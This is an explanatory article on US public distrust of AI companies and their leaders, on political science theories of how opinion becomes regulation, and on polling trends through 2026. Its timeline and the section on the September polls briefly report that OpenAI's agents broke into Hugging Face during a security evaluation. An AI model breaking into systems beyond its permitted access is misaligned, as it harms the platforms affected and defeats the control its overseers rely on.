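# Public hostility to AI companies and tech leaders, and its effect on AI regulation

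## AI companies, their leaders and the rules in dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies build or sell advanced AI models, the software behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. By late 2026 most Americans distrusted the people who run these companies and wanted government to slow the technology down or hold it to independent safety standards. AI had also become an issue in election campaigns. It is less clear whether this anger changes the rules for AI companies. Party control, money and the interests of other industries also influence legislators, and public hostility can last for years without leading to a law. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where the largest Western AI companies have their headquarters.

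### Who the public has in mind

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose chatbot ChatGPT introduced many people to AI in November 2022. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google (led by Sundar Pichai), Microsoft (Satya Nadella) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, were already among the world's largest companies when they began selling AI models. xAI is Elon Musk's AI venture; he also heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. These firms depend on suppliers that often face the same hostility, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and companies like Amazon and Oracle that rent out computing power.

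"Tech leaders" is a looser term. In August 2026 CNBC and Generation Labs asked Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. The nine included Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, and the investor Peter Thiel, according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026). The phrase "tech elite" covers this wider circle of founders, chief executives and investors who control large technology firms.

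Some tech leaders are far better known than others. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) takes its title from a result of an April 2026 survey of 2,000 adults. Two companion pages, *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026), put the share unfamiliar with Altman at 31% and with Musk at 2%. Only 6% had never heard of Zuckerberg when the Pew Research Center asked about him, soon after he ended fact-checking on Meta's platforms. Survey answers about "tech leaders" in general may therefore reflect feelings about Musk and Zuckerberg, who were famous well before the AI boom, more than feelings about people whose main business is AI.

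### The techlash

Large technology firms had lost much of their popularity before ChatGPT existed. Public and political opinion turned against them around 2017, and journalists called this the "techlash." Oxford Languages shortlisted the word in *Word of the Year 2018* (2018) and traced it to the title of a 2013 article in The Economist. The main cause of the techlash was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which political campaigns paid to use data taken from millions of Facebook users to influence voters. People also complained about harassment on social media, election interference and the size of the firms.

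The share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019). Positive views fell by similar amounts in both parties. The Knight Foundation's *Techlash* (2020), a study with the pollster Gallup, also described hostility to technology companies as widespread and bipartisan. The writer Rob Walker doubted that the hostility was deep, because people kept using and loving their devices whatever they told each other online, according to The Week's *The backlash to the tech backlash*. His point is fair, but people can resent a company and still depend on what it sells, and the same combination of resentment and dependence has returned with AI.

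The government responded, but slowly. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, fined Facebook a record $5 billion for privacy breaches. Gulf Times' *Top digital firms under pressure from all sides* discussed that fine alongside a Justice Department antitrust investigation and Amazon's decision to give up a planned second headquarters in New York City after residents and local politicians opposed it. The Amazon dispute now looks like a forerunner of the fights over data centers. The Biden administration then took Amazon, Google and Meta to court over their market power. *The great American techlash* (Ball, 2026), a commentary written after the midterms, argues that Lina Khan, the FTC's chair under Biden, failed to get results in her four years and left the industry stronger and resentful. The Niskanen Center's *Taming Big Tech*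 judged that all these measures fell far short of giving the public lasting control over the industry.

Lawsuits have since cost the companies more than that record fine. In August 2026 Meta settled claims that its platforms endangered children. Axios' *Big Tech faces Big Resistance* (2026) put the settlement at $17 billion, while McDowell News' *RARE MOMENT OF UNITY* (2026) put it at $18 billion and counted 48 states among the plaintiffs. Meta must also limit how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook each day. Early estimates of its possible liability exceeded $1 trillion, so the settlement was arguably lenient. It came some eight years after Cambridge Analytica, and states won it by suing, which suggests that hostility to AI may not produce rules quickly.

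### Executives and the second Trump administration

Several of the executives whom the techlash had hurt grew visibly close to Donald Trump after he won the 2024 election. Altman had once described Trump as "unfit to be president" (Shultz, 2026, *OpenAI, Meta Float Post-Midterm PR Strategy*), but in December 2024 he planned to give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inauguration fund. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta had given the same sum a day earlier and that Amazon intended to match it. The fund raised a record $239 million, more than double the total for Trump's first inauguration, according to an election filing described in Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Musk had already spent more than $200 million supporting Trump's campaign.

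At the inauguration on January 20, 2025, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Apple's Tim Cook and TikTok's Shou Zi Chew sat directly behind Trump's family. They were closer to the president than his Cabinet nominees were (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech favored with better seats than Cabinet nominees at Trump inauguration*, 2025). Such seats usually go to relatives, past presidents and honored guests. Newsday (2025) reported the seating alongside Joe Biden's farewell address, in which he had warned of an oligarchy of tech billionaires. Trump replied that the executives had deserted Biden of their own accord and that their money would buy them nothing. Photographs of the row have illustrated articles about the industry's politics ever since.

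Musk and the venture capitalist David Sacks then took government posts. Musk helped lead a drive to cut federal agencies, and Sacks became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Political Wire's *Silicon Valley’s Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes the Washington Post as reporting that the administration meanwhile rolled back regulations and embraced the rapid expansion of AI. *Americans View Tech CEO Influence in the Trump Administration as a Negative*, by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that most Americans believed tech executives had influence over the administration, and that about half called this a bad thing. In October 2026 Trump gave medals to Musk, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin.

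Trump may have wanted light regulation anyway, so none of this proves that the executives wrote the policy. A gift or a good seat shows that they had access to him, but not that they influenced him. There is better evidence of influence on a safety pledge that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg began thinking about what became the pledge at a state dinner the week before. If so, the head of a regulated company helped write the terms, although the account of the dinner comes from a single unnamed source.

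AI companies were also never united. Anthropic refused to lift safeguards that prevent its models from being used for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a "supply chain risk." The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* contrasts that dispute with the agreements that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others signed with the Pentagon. Even so, the inauguration led many voters to associate the whole industry with one party, and opinion of the firms has split along party lines. In 2019 Democrats viewed the firms more favorably than Republicans did, by ten points. By May 2026 Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies, and the partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation score had grown from one point to twelve in two years, according to Axios's (2026) annual ranking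 with the Harris Poll.

### The main choices in regulation

**Safety testing and disclosure.** Developers test their most capable models, often called frontier models, for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. People disagree about who should run the tests, whether companies must publish the results, and whether a government may hold back a model that fails. In 2026 the US federal approach was voluntary. Trump ordered a framework in June for reviewing advanced models, and officials briefed the leading companies in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted that firms that were not at the briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without having seen the terms.

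The September pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, followed the same approach. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, which commits them to "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding." *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start," whereas Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. A legal mandate would differ mainly in that companies could be penalized for skipping the audits.

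Proposed rules to protect children are modeled on the social media cases. Legislators can require age checks or time limits, or restrict particular features, as Meta's settlement does for some beauty filters. Proposals for chatbots also address whether they may discuss subjects such as sex or self-harm with minors, and whether companies may offer children artificial companions at all.

**Liability.** Liability law determines who pays when a product causes harm. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A legal shield would protect developers that meet certain conditions. Ball argues that the industry wants rules on "existential risk" to humanity, but also wants limited product liability and permission to train models on other people's work. If he is right, a company can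 sincerely ask for regulation and still oppose the kind that would cost it most.

**Limits on data centers.** Data centers are buildings full of computers that train and run AI models and support other online services. Residents object to their noise and their demand for water and electricity, and some complain that nobody told them a project was coming. Local governments can refuse permits or attach conditions, and legislators and utility regulators can decide who pays for new power lines and power plants. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed a pledge that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices, as the White House announced in *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). This too was a promise and not a law. AI companies often need a town council's permission to grow, which social media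 companies did not, and Axios identifies this as a special weakness of the industry.

One dispute is over preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters argue that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules for one product. Opponents answer that states often act when Congress does not, and that overriding state laws without setting a federal standard would leave no rules in place.

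"Moratorium," meaning a temporary ban, has two uses in these debates. Many in the industry have favored a moratorium on state AI laws, which would stop states from enforcing them for some years. The industry's opponents ask for a moratorium on data centers, which stops companies from building them. A voter could easily tell a pollster that she supports "a moratorium on AI" and mean nearly the opposite of what a lobbyist means.

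Money enters these disputes largely through elections. One of several routes is the super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. In the Korean article *트럼프와 밀착했던 美 빅테크 '역풍'*, Kim (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on the industry's retreat after the midterms and put big technology companies' support for Republican campaign groups at more than $600 million.

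### Technology, firms and leaders

People may be hostile to AI itself, to the companies or to their leaders, and can hold one of these attitudes without the others, though commentators often write of a single "AI backlash." Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in October 2026. But fewer than one in five adults trusted technology companies to manage AI in a July YouGov poll cited by McDowell News, although most had recently used it. Among the young adults in the CNBC survey, only 35% trusted Nadella, the most trusted of the nine executives.

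These figures come from different questions put to different groups, so they cannot show exactly how much less popular the leaders are than their products. Wilkins gives the same warning about the CNBC results. The figures do show that one attitude is a poor guide to another. Reputations also vary between firms. Axios ranked Anthropic 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in America and OpenAI 68th. Anthropic's ranking came a month after half of Americans told Verasight they did not know who Amodei was, which suggests that a firm's reputation does not depend on its chief executive's.

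Whether people are hostile to the technology, the companies or their leaders matters for regulation because laws act on products and companies. Someone who fears the technology may want mandatory testing or a slower pace, while someone who distrusts the companies may care more about liability. Dislike of Musk or Altman doesn't point to any obvious law, but it may still affect regulation less directly by making politicians wary of associating with them.

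### Turning points, 2022–2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- **May 2023:** Altman and other AI leaders sign a statement that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- **November 2024:** Trump wins the presidential election, and leading tech executives congratulate him.
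- **January 2025:** Technology executives sit behind Trump's family at his inauguration.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **March 2026:** AI and cloud companies sign the White House pledge on electricity prices.
- **April 2026:** A man throws a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation.
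- **August 2026:** Meta settles the states' child-safety claims.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the voluntary White House accord on AI safety.
- **November 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

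## How public opinion can change regulation, and why it often does not

The simplest account is that public anger leads to regulation. *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation*, a May 2025 commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, applied this account to AI. It described a reform cycle, seen with cars, television and the internet, in which advocates promote the benefits of a new technology, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention, and policymakers typically respond with new rules. At the time, tech executives had unusual access to the Trump administration, and Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The commentary predicted that a backlash could reverse many of the industry's gains. It cited a survey in which 72% of US adults had concerns about AI, and noted that voters were less divided by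 party over technology than over most other subjects.

The backlash has since arrived. Its effect on regulation is harder to judge, because the commentary gave no date for the regulatory response and no reason why a legislator would side with worried voters against well-organized companies. The response can also be very slow. Congress first ordered federal safety standards for cars in 1966, nearly six decades after Ford introduced the Model T. Political science research on whether and how public anger leads to law gives reasons both to expect new rules and to doubt that they will come.

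### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that business usually gets its way when the public is not paying attention, a pattern he calls "quiet politics." "Business Power and Democratic Politics," a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), puts it this way: "business power goes down as political salience goes up." His evidence came from the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can bring layoffs and reorganizations, but few voters follow the rules that govern them, so parties and legislatures in Europe and Japan left the subject largely to organized managers. Culpepper attributed the managers' success to skilled lobbying and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations.

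Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A legislator who knows that voters are not watching loses nothing by deferring to lobbyists who understand the subject better. Once voters are watching, the legislator may lose votes by deferring. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest. These were a dull technical matter until the energy company Enron collapsed, after which managers lost most of their power to shape the outcome.

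People can be hostile to AI companies without the issue being salient to them. Someone may tell a pollster that she distrusts AI companies but never think of them when she votes, and on Culpepper's account that kind of distrust changes little. His theory also implies that AI companies could lose on an issue that gets a lot of public attention, such as a data center near a town, and still win on one that gets little, such as the technical standard for an audit. They could even lose the vote on a popular law and then regain much of what they lost while officials write the detailed rules.

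Ten years later, Culpepper returned to the theory in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). Populist parties had taught voters to distrust experts and elites, which weakened the deference that business relied on. Large firms, especially technology companies, were also lobbying more on their own and less through business associations. Lobbying alone can leave them exposed. After the financial crisis, once British banks saw that the government would impose harsh reforms, they stopped lobbying together and each fought for its own interests. AI companies are similarly divided, and a government could exploit those divisions.

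Business still has what political scientists call structural power, which it gets because governments depend on private investment. Culpepper describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, which voters resented and the government could do without, but kept courting German carmakers, whose factories were central to its plans for growth. AI companies are unpopular like the banks, but many politicians see them as vital to growth, like the carmakers, so the Hungarian case does not show how a government will treat them.

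### How a scandal makes an issue loud

In *Billionaire Backlash*, a book about corporate scandals, Culpepper and Harvard's Taeku Lee propose an explanation for how salience rises. They argue that most people have a diffuse wish for tighter control of business but don't act on it, which they call "latent opinion." A scandal turns this wish into outrage, and legislators who normally protect an industry find it embarrassing to continue. For a time, "policy entrepreneurs," meaning officials or campaigners with a proposal ready, can get laws passed that would otherwise fail. According to a review in Prospect, the two first noticed this pattern in the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform that followed the 2008 crash. In their view, the crash alone was not enough to produce a robust law.

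Public outrage also needs a specific target. In *Weathering the billionaire backlash*, an article for the magazine Spear's, Culpepper wrote that voters who see corporate wrongdoing tend to conclude that the whole system is rotten, but that it is hard to stay angry at a system. They direct their anger at a person or company that represents it, as they did with Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook after Cambridge Analytica. Dislike of a particular executive may therefore matter more for regulation than the reasons for that dislike suggest.

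Experiments support the first part of this theory. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Lee and Jae-Hee Jung put news coverage of bank scandals into surveys in six countries, then asked people how much financial regulation they wanted. The surveys had 27,673 participants, according to Culpepper's (2021) summary for a talk. Several kinds of scandal story increased support for regulation. The stories that did so most consistently connected the scandal to political capture, in which companies gain control over the officials who should restrain them. The published article (2023) reports the same basic result from another survey wave with different scandals.

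This finding suggests that an AI accident would create more demand for rules if people also believed that the companies had bought off the government. The photographs from Trump's inauguration make that belief easy to encourage. But the experiments measured only what people wanted, and public demand does not produce a law by itself. Case histories such as that of Dodd-Frank show some of how public demand becomes law, but a full test would also count the scandals that led to little or no regulation, such as Cambridge Analytica, after which the American public gained little lasting control over the industry.

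### The public as a thermostat

Polls on regulation usually ask whether government should do more or less. The answers depend partly on what government is already doing, a point that Christopher Wlezien turned into a model in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). He wrote the public's relative preference, R, as the difference between the level of policy it wants, P∗, and the level it has, P:

R = P∗ − P

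Over time, the change in R equals the change in P∗ minus the change in P. Suppose the public wants AI regulation at level 7 on a ten-point scale (P∗) and current rules stand at 4 (P), so R is 3. If government repeals some rules and policy falls to 2, R rises to 5, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. If a new law raises policy to 6, R falls to 1. The public behaves like a thermostat, in that it wants more regulation only while policy is below its preferred level.

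Wlezien tested the model on federal spending between 1977 and 1991. He measured opinion with annual surveys that asked whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount, subtracting the share who answered "too much" from the share who answered "too little." After he controlled for changes in hostility toward the Soviet Union, a 1% rise in defense appropriations was associated with a 2.7-point fall in this measure. For social programs as a whole, the fall was only 0.18 points. People mostly did not react to the budgets of individual social programs, which Wlezien attributed to a lack of information about them. In *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), an interview by the Niskanen Center, he and Stuart Soroka argued that news coverage gives the public as a whole, not just its best-informed members, a good enough sense of where policy is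 heading.

The defense result rests on only 15 yearly observations, and spending is much easier to follow than AI regulation, which has no budget line. The model also may not apply to AI. Mary Layton Atkinson and three colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that it describes opinion on partisan issues, whereas opinion on cultural change follows long trends. AI could turn out to be either kind of issue.

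Even so, the equation helps in interpreting polls. A growing majority for AI regulation may mean that people have become more hostile to AI, or that the federal government has withdrawn rules they wanted to keep. The model also implies a problem for campaigners, because if voters mistake a weak law or a voluntary pledge for real regulation, their demand for more should fall before the rules have changed much.

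### Do average citizens have any influence?

*Testing Theories of American Politics*, a well-known 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, gives a bleaker view. Newspapers took it as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not used that word for their result. According to a critical review by Bashir (2015), they took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether each change took place within four years. They then compared three predictors of the outcome: the views of people in the middle of the income distribution, the views of people at the 90th percentile, and the positions of interest groups.

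Gilens and Page first tested separately how well the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups predicted policy, and each seemed to matter. The coefficient was 0.64 for average citizens and 0.81 for the affluent, where a higher number means a stronger link with policy. When they put all three predictors into the same model, the coefficient for average citizens dropped to 0.03, while it was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

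Critics replied that the two income groups are too alike for such a comparison. J. Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the rich and the middle-income group agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich won 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a gap small enough to be due to chance. But the government adopted 37% of the proposed changes that only the rich favored, compared with 26% of those that only the middle-income group favored.

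Bashir also pointed out that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines policy. His simulation, which suggested that the method could easily miss real middle-class influence, is less convincing because he kept only about one in twenty of his simulated datasets, and that selection itself lowered the estimates.

The latest reply is *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), by Peter Enns of Cornell and the polling firm Verasight. It reexamines Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at policies on which income groups' support differed by more than ten points. Among the policies that the rich liked more than the poor did, those with more support from the poor were still more likely to be adopted. The same was true among the policies that the poor liked more, but these were less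 likely to pass overall. Pooling the two sets made support from the poor look almost irrelevant, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The 2014 study used a different method, and Enns found that its result was sensitive to an uncertain correction for survey error. When he treated the public as one group, its opinion predicted policy at least as well as the positions of business groups did.

Enns does not claim to have shown that government responds equally to everyone, because the income groups' preferences are too similar to tell whose it follows. The data also don't cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the pay of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. When the statistician Andrew Gelman asked about this on his blog in May 2026, Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply above that level. The dispute is therefore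 of little help in judging the power of Musk or Zuckerberg. It also concerns only proposals that pollsters asked about, which leaves out much of quiet politics.

Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class. Gilens answered in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them. An AI safety law that voters and a large AI company both supported would therefore not show that voters had influence. Rules that voters want and AI companies oppose are a better test of whether public opinion affects regulation.

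### Parties

Parties choose which of the public's wishes to act on. According to the theory of issue ownership, voters believe that one party handles a given issue better than the other, and each party tries to make elections about the issues it owns. An issue that neither party owns may get little effort from either, even if most voters agree on it. A party that owns an issue has a reason to act on it, but its opponents may then have a reason to resist. AI could therefore become a more prominent issue and also a harder one to legislate on, especially when different parties hold Congress and the White House.

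The party that wins a seat also has a large effect on how the person holding it votes. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall measured this in *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results* (2017) by comparing places where a party barely won with places where it barely lost. Chance largely decides such close races, so voters in the two sets of places should be similar, and later differences in representation should come from the result. Their 2015 summary of the research reported that a barely elected Republican was 40 percent more likely to vote conservatively in Congress than the Democrat would have been. Because incumbents are hard to remove, the effects lasted at least a decade in every legislature they studied, and were still visible after three decades in the Senate and the lower chambers of state legislatures.

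Neither candidate in such a race matches the views of the voter in the middle, and the winner's party may hold the seat long after local opinion has moved. Public anger could therefore matter a great deal if it tips a close election, but very little otherwise. This finding may not apply to every AI bill, because the study measured votes on a scale from liberal to conservative and AI bills do not always divide the parties that way. In July 2025, for example, all but one senator voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws.

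### Five routes from opinion to law

A legislator may change her vote if she fears it would lose her the next election. Voters must notice the vote, care about it and be willing to punish her for it, and these conditions seldom all hold. LegBranch's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* found that opponents of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, were about ten percentage points less likely to reelect a member who had voted for it. The other votes in the study had no apparent effect. If fear of losing affects votes on AI regulation, we should see sitting legislators in both parties change their positions, with those in close races moving furthest as an election approaches. Support that comes only from members who always favored regulation would count against this explanation.

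Voters can also change AI regulation by replacing legislators. If this is how the rules change, returning members should vote on AI much as they did before, and the change should come from newly elected members. This can happen even if few people voted because of AI, since a party that wins on the economy also brings its technology policy into office. If candidates who campaigned against AI companies did better than similar candidates of the same party who did not, that would suggest anger at the companies mattered. Trump could also veto new federal bills, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

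How politicians interpret an election may matter too. The day after the midterms, the blogger Gabriel Stein argued in *A big tech election* (2026) that reformers should promote the view that voters had rejected Silicon Valley, because such interpretations may influence legislators' later votes more than opinion in their districts does. He cited Fowler and Hall in support, but they measured the effect of who won, not how people explained the victory.

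**Direct votes.** Ballot measures let citizens bypass their representatives. Switzerland has the most experience with them, and Culpepper's 2021 article shows that business can lose there even when it is united, as it did on immigration and executive pay. But Swiss business associations helped defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-size firms. If direct votes work for AI, we should see voters approve restrictions in both Republican and Democratic areas, despite heavy company spending, and officials enforce the results. The United States has no national referendum, so ballot measures there can produce only state and local rules.

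**Agenda-setting.** Public concern can change which subjects legislators take up, even when it does not change their opinions. Journalists report an incident, a committee holds a hearing, and someone revives a bill that had received little attention. If this happens with AI, hearings and bills should cluster after widely reported incidents and address the same harm, and old proposals should suddenly advance. Stories about children and chatbots, for example, would lead to child-safety rules rather than general audits. If the timing of bills instead follows the legislative calendar or the companies' own requests, public concern is probably not setting the agenda.

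**Companies acting in advance.** A company that expects a strict law may offer a concession to avoid it. Public opinion then changes what the company does without a new law. If AI companies are doing this, their commitments should come when a bill looks likely to pass, address the subject of that bill, and go furthest where the threat of legislation is most credible. Companies might also let their promises lapse once that threat has passed. The White House pledges of 2026 on electricity prices and on safety are possible examples, but companies also make promises to reassure customers and investors, and timing alone cannot show which motive led to a pledge. Stronger evidence would be internal documents that mention the bill, or a company making a concession only in states that threaten to legislate.

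## National surveys on AI companies and their leaders

In a telephone poll on September 24–27, 2026, 74% of American adults expressed distrust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked how much trust they had in these leaders, 45% said none at all, 29% said "not so much", 21% said some and 3% said a lot.

Most respondents also wanted mandatory rules for AI companies. 86% favored requiring the companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development," and 9% were against. 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. The result on standards is more informative because that question included a drawback, while almost anyone can agree that guardrails matter. But the question didn't include another possible drawback, losing ground to China. Claims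 Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reported that 69% of the 1,202 adults surveyed thought it important to stay ahead of China, but noted that it is unclear how they would rank that aim against safety.

Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do next. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. News reports combined these figures to say that nearly eight in ten Americans favored slowing or stopping AI, which can make the public sound more radical than it is. Even the 30% chose a pause that would end after an evaluation, which is closer to a demand for safety testing than to a permanent ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), about another September poll, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development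 but not stop it.

The interviews took place after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Dario Amodei had promised to slow work on Anthropic's most advanced models. The interviews ended two days before Trump announced the voluntary White House accord, so the poll cannot measure whether the accord reassured anyone. Respondents could also want a slowdown without being hostile to every AI company, since Amodei wanted one too by then.

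The Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults in almost the same week and got a milder result. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% chose "too fast," 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow." Part of the gap between this 64% and Quinnipiac's 77% is probably due to the wording, since AP-NORC asked about the present speed, whereas Quinnipiac's "stop" option included a reason. Earlier polls on speed gave similar answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Trump opposes any slowdown, but only about a third of the AP-NORC sample thought the pace was right or too slow.

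About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

### Attitudes to AI itself since 2021

The Pew Research Center has the longest comparable series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six surveys:

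| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the increase in general concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT appeared. The 2021 survey used a longer introduction to the question, but this cannot explain the increase, because the December 2022 survey used the current wording and got almost the same result as in 2021. General concern has hardly changed since, with no visible shift after Trump's inauguration or the first fights over data centers. However, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

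Pollsters who word the question differently still find more negative than positive views. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, written for the website Our World in Data, Roser (2026) compared surveys by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center. He included only surveys with probability samples, which are chosen at random, and left out the many polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because these can be badly wrong. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, only 3% did.

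In all five surveys, more people gave negative answers than positive ones, but the size of the gap depended on the answer options. Only 9% gave the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which had a middle option, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, which did not. Strong opinions were mostly negative. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good.

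In a March NBC News poll of registered voters, 26% had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative feelings (Smith, 2026, *Poll*). Of the subjects in the survey, only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular. Asked whether AI's risks or benefits were greater, 57% chose the risks and 34% chose the benefits.

Roser's title slightly overstates the case, because some questions draw more favorable answers than unfavorable ones. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. Navigator Research's October poll found opinion almost evenly divided. Much of the public's unease may also be milder than hostility. When YouGov (2026) let people pick any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI, the most common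 choice was "cautious" (54%), ahead of "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%).

Offering a neutral option can also change how local opinion appears in polls. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data center in their community and 24% supported one. A survey that overlapped with it, described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), found 49% against new data centers in their area, 21% in favor, and 30% neutral. Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in both, but a politician who saw only the first poll might think almost nobody was undecided.

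### How to read a trend

Quinnipiac University has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. It published the first results in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and reused the title and question in later polls.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
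| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| Adults interviewed | 1,562 | 1,397 | 1,202 |
| Published margin of error | ±2.5 | ±3.3 | ±3.5 |

It would be easy to read this as a backlash that grew and then began to fade. Whether the numbers support that depends on the margins of error. A margin of ±3.3 points means that if a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.3 points of the true figure. When we compare two separate polls, both can be off, so the margin for the change is larger than either poll's own margin. If the two margins are m₁ and m₂, the margin for the change is:

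√(m₁² + m₂²)

For April 2025 to March 2026, this gives √(2.5² + 3.3²), or about 4.1 points. The March margin includes the design effect, the precision a poll loses when the pollster weights the answers to match the population. But the April margin appears to leave it out, because it equals the margin for a simple random sample of 1,562 people. Enlarging the April margin in the same proportion as March's raises it to about 3.1 points, and the margin for the change to 4.5. The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, more than twice that margin, so sampling error alone does not explain the increase.

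The margin of error for the change from March to September 2026 is √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points. The share fell by only 2 points, which could easily be chance, so we can't tell from these polls whether opinion softened slightly, hardened slightly or stayed the same. September's figure is still 9 points above that of April 2025. By the same test, the rise in opposition to a local data center between March and September, from 65% to 72%, is probably real.

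The table also shows that the share with no opinion fell by 7 points between April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error, so optimism may not have declined at all. The simplest explanation for the increase is that many undecided people turned against AI, but each poll interviewed different people, so we can't confirm this.

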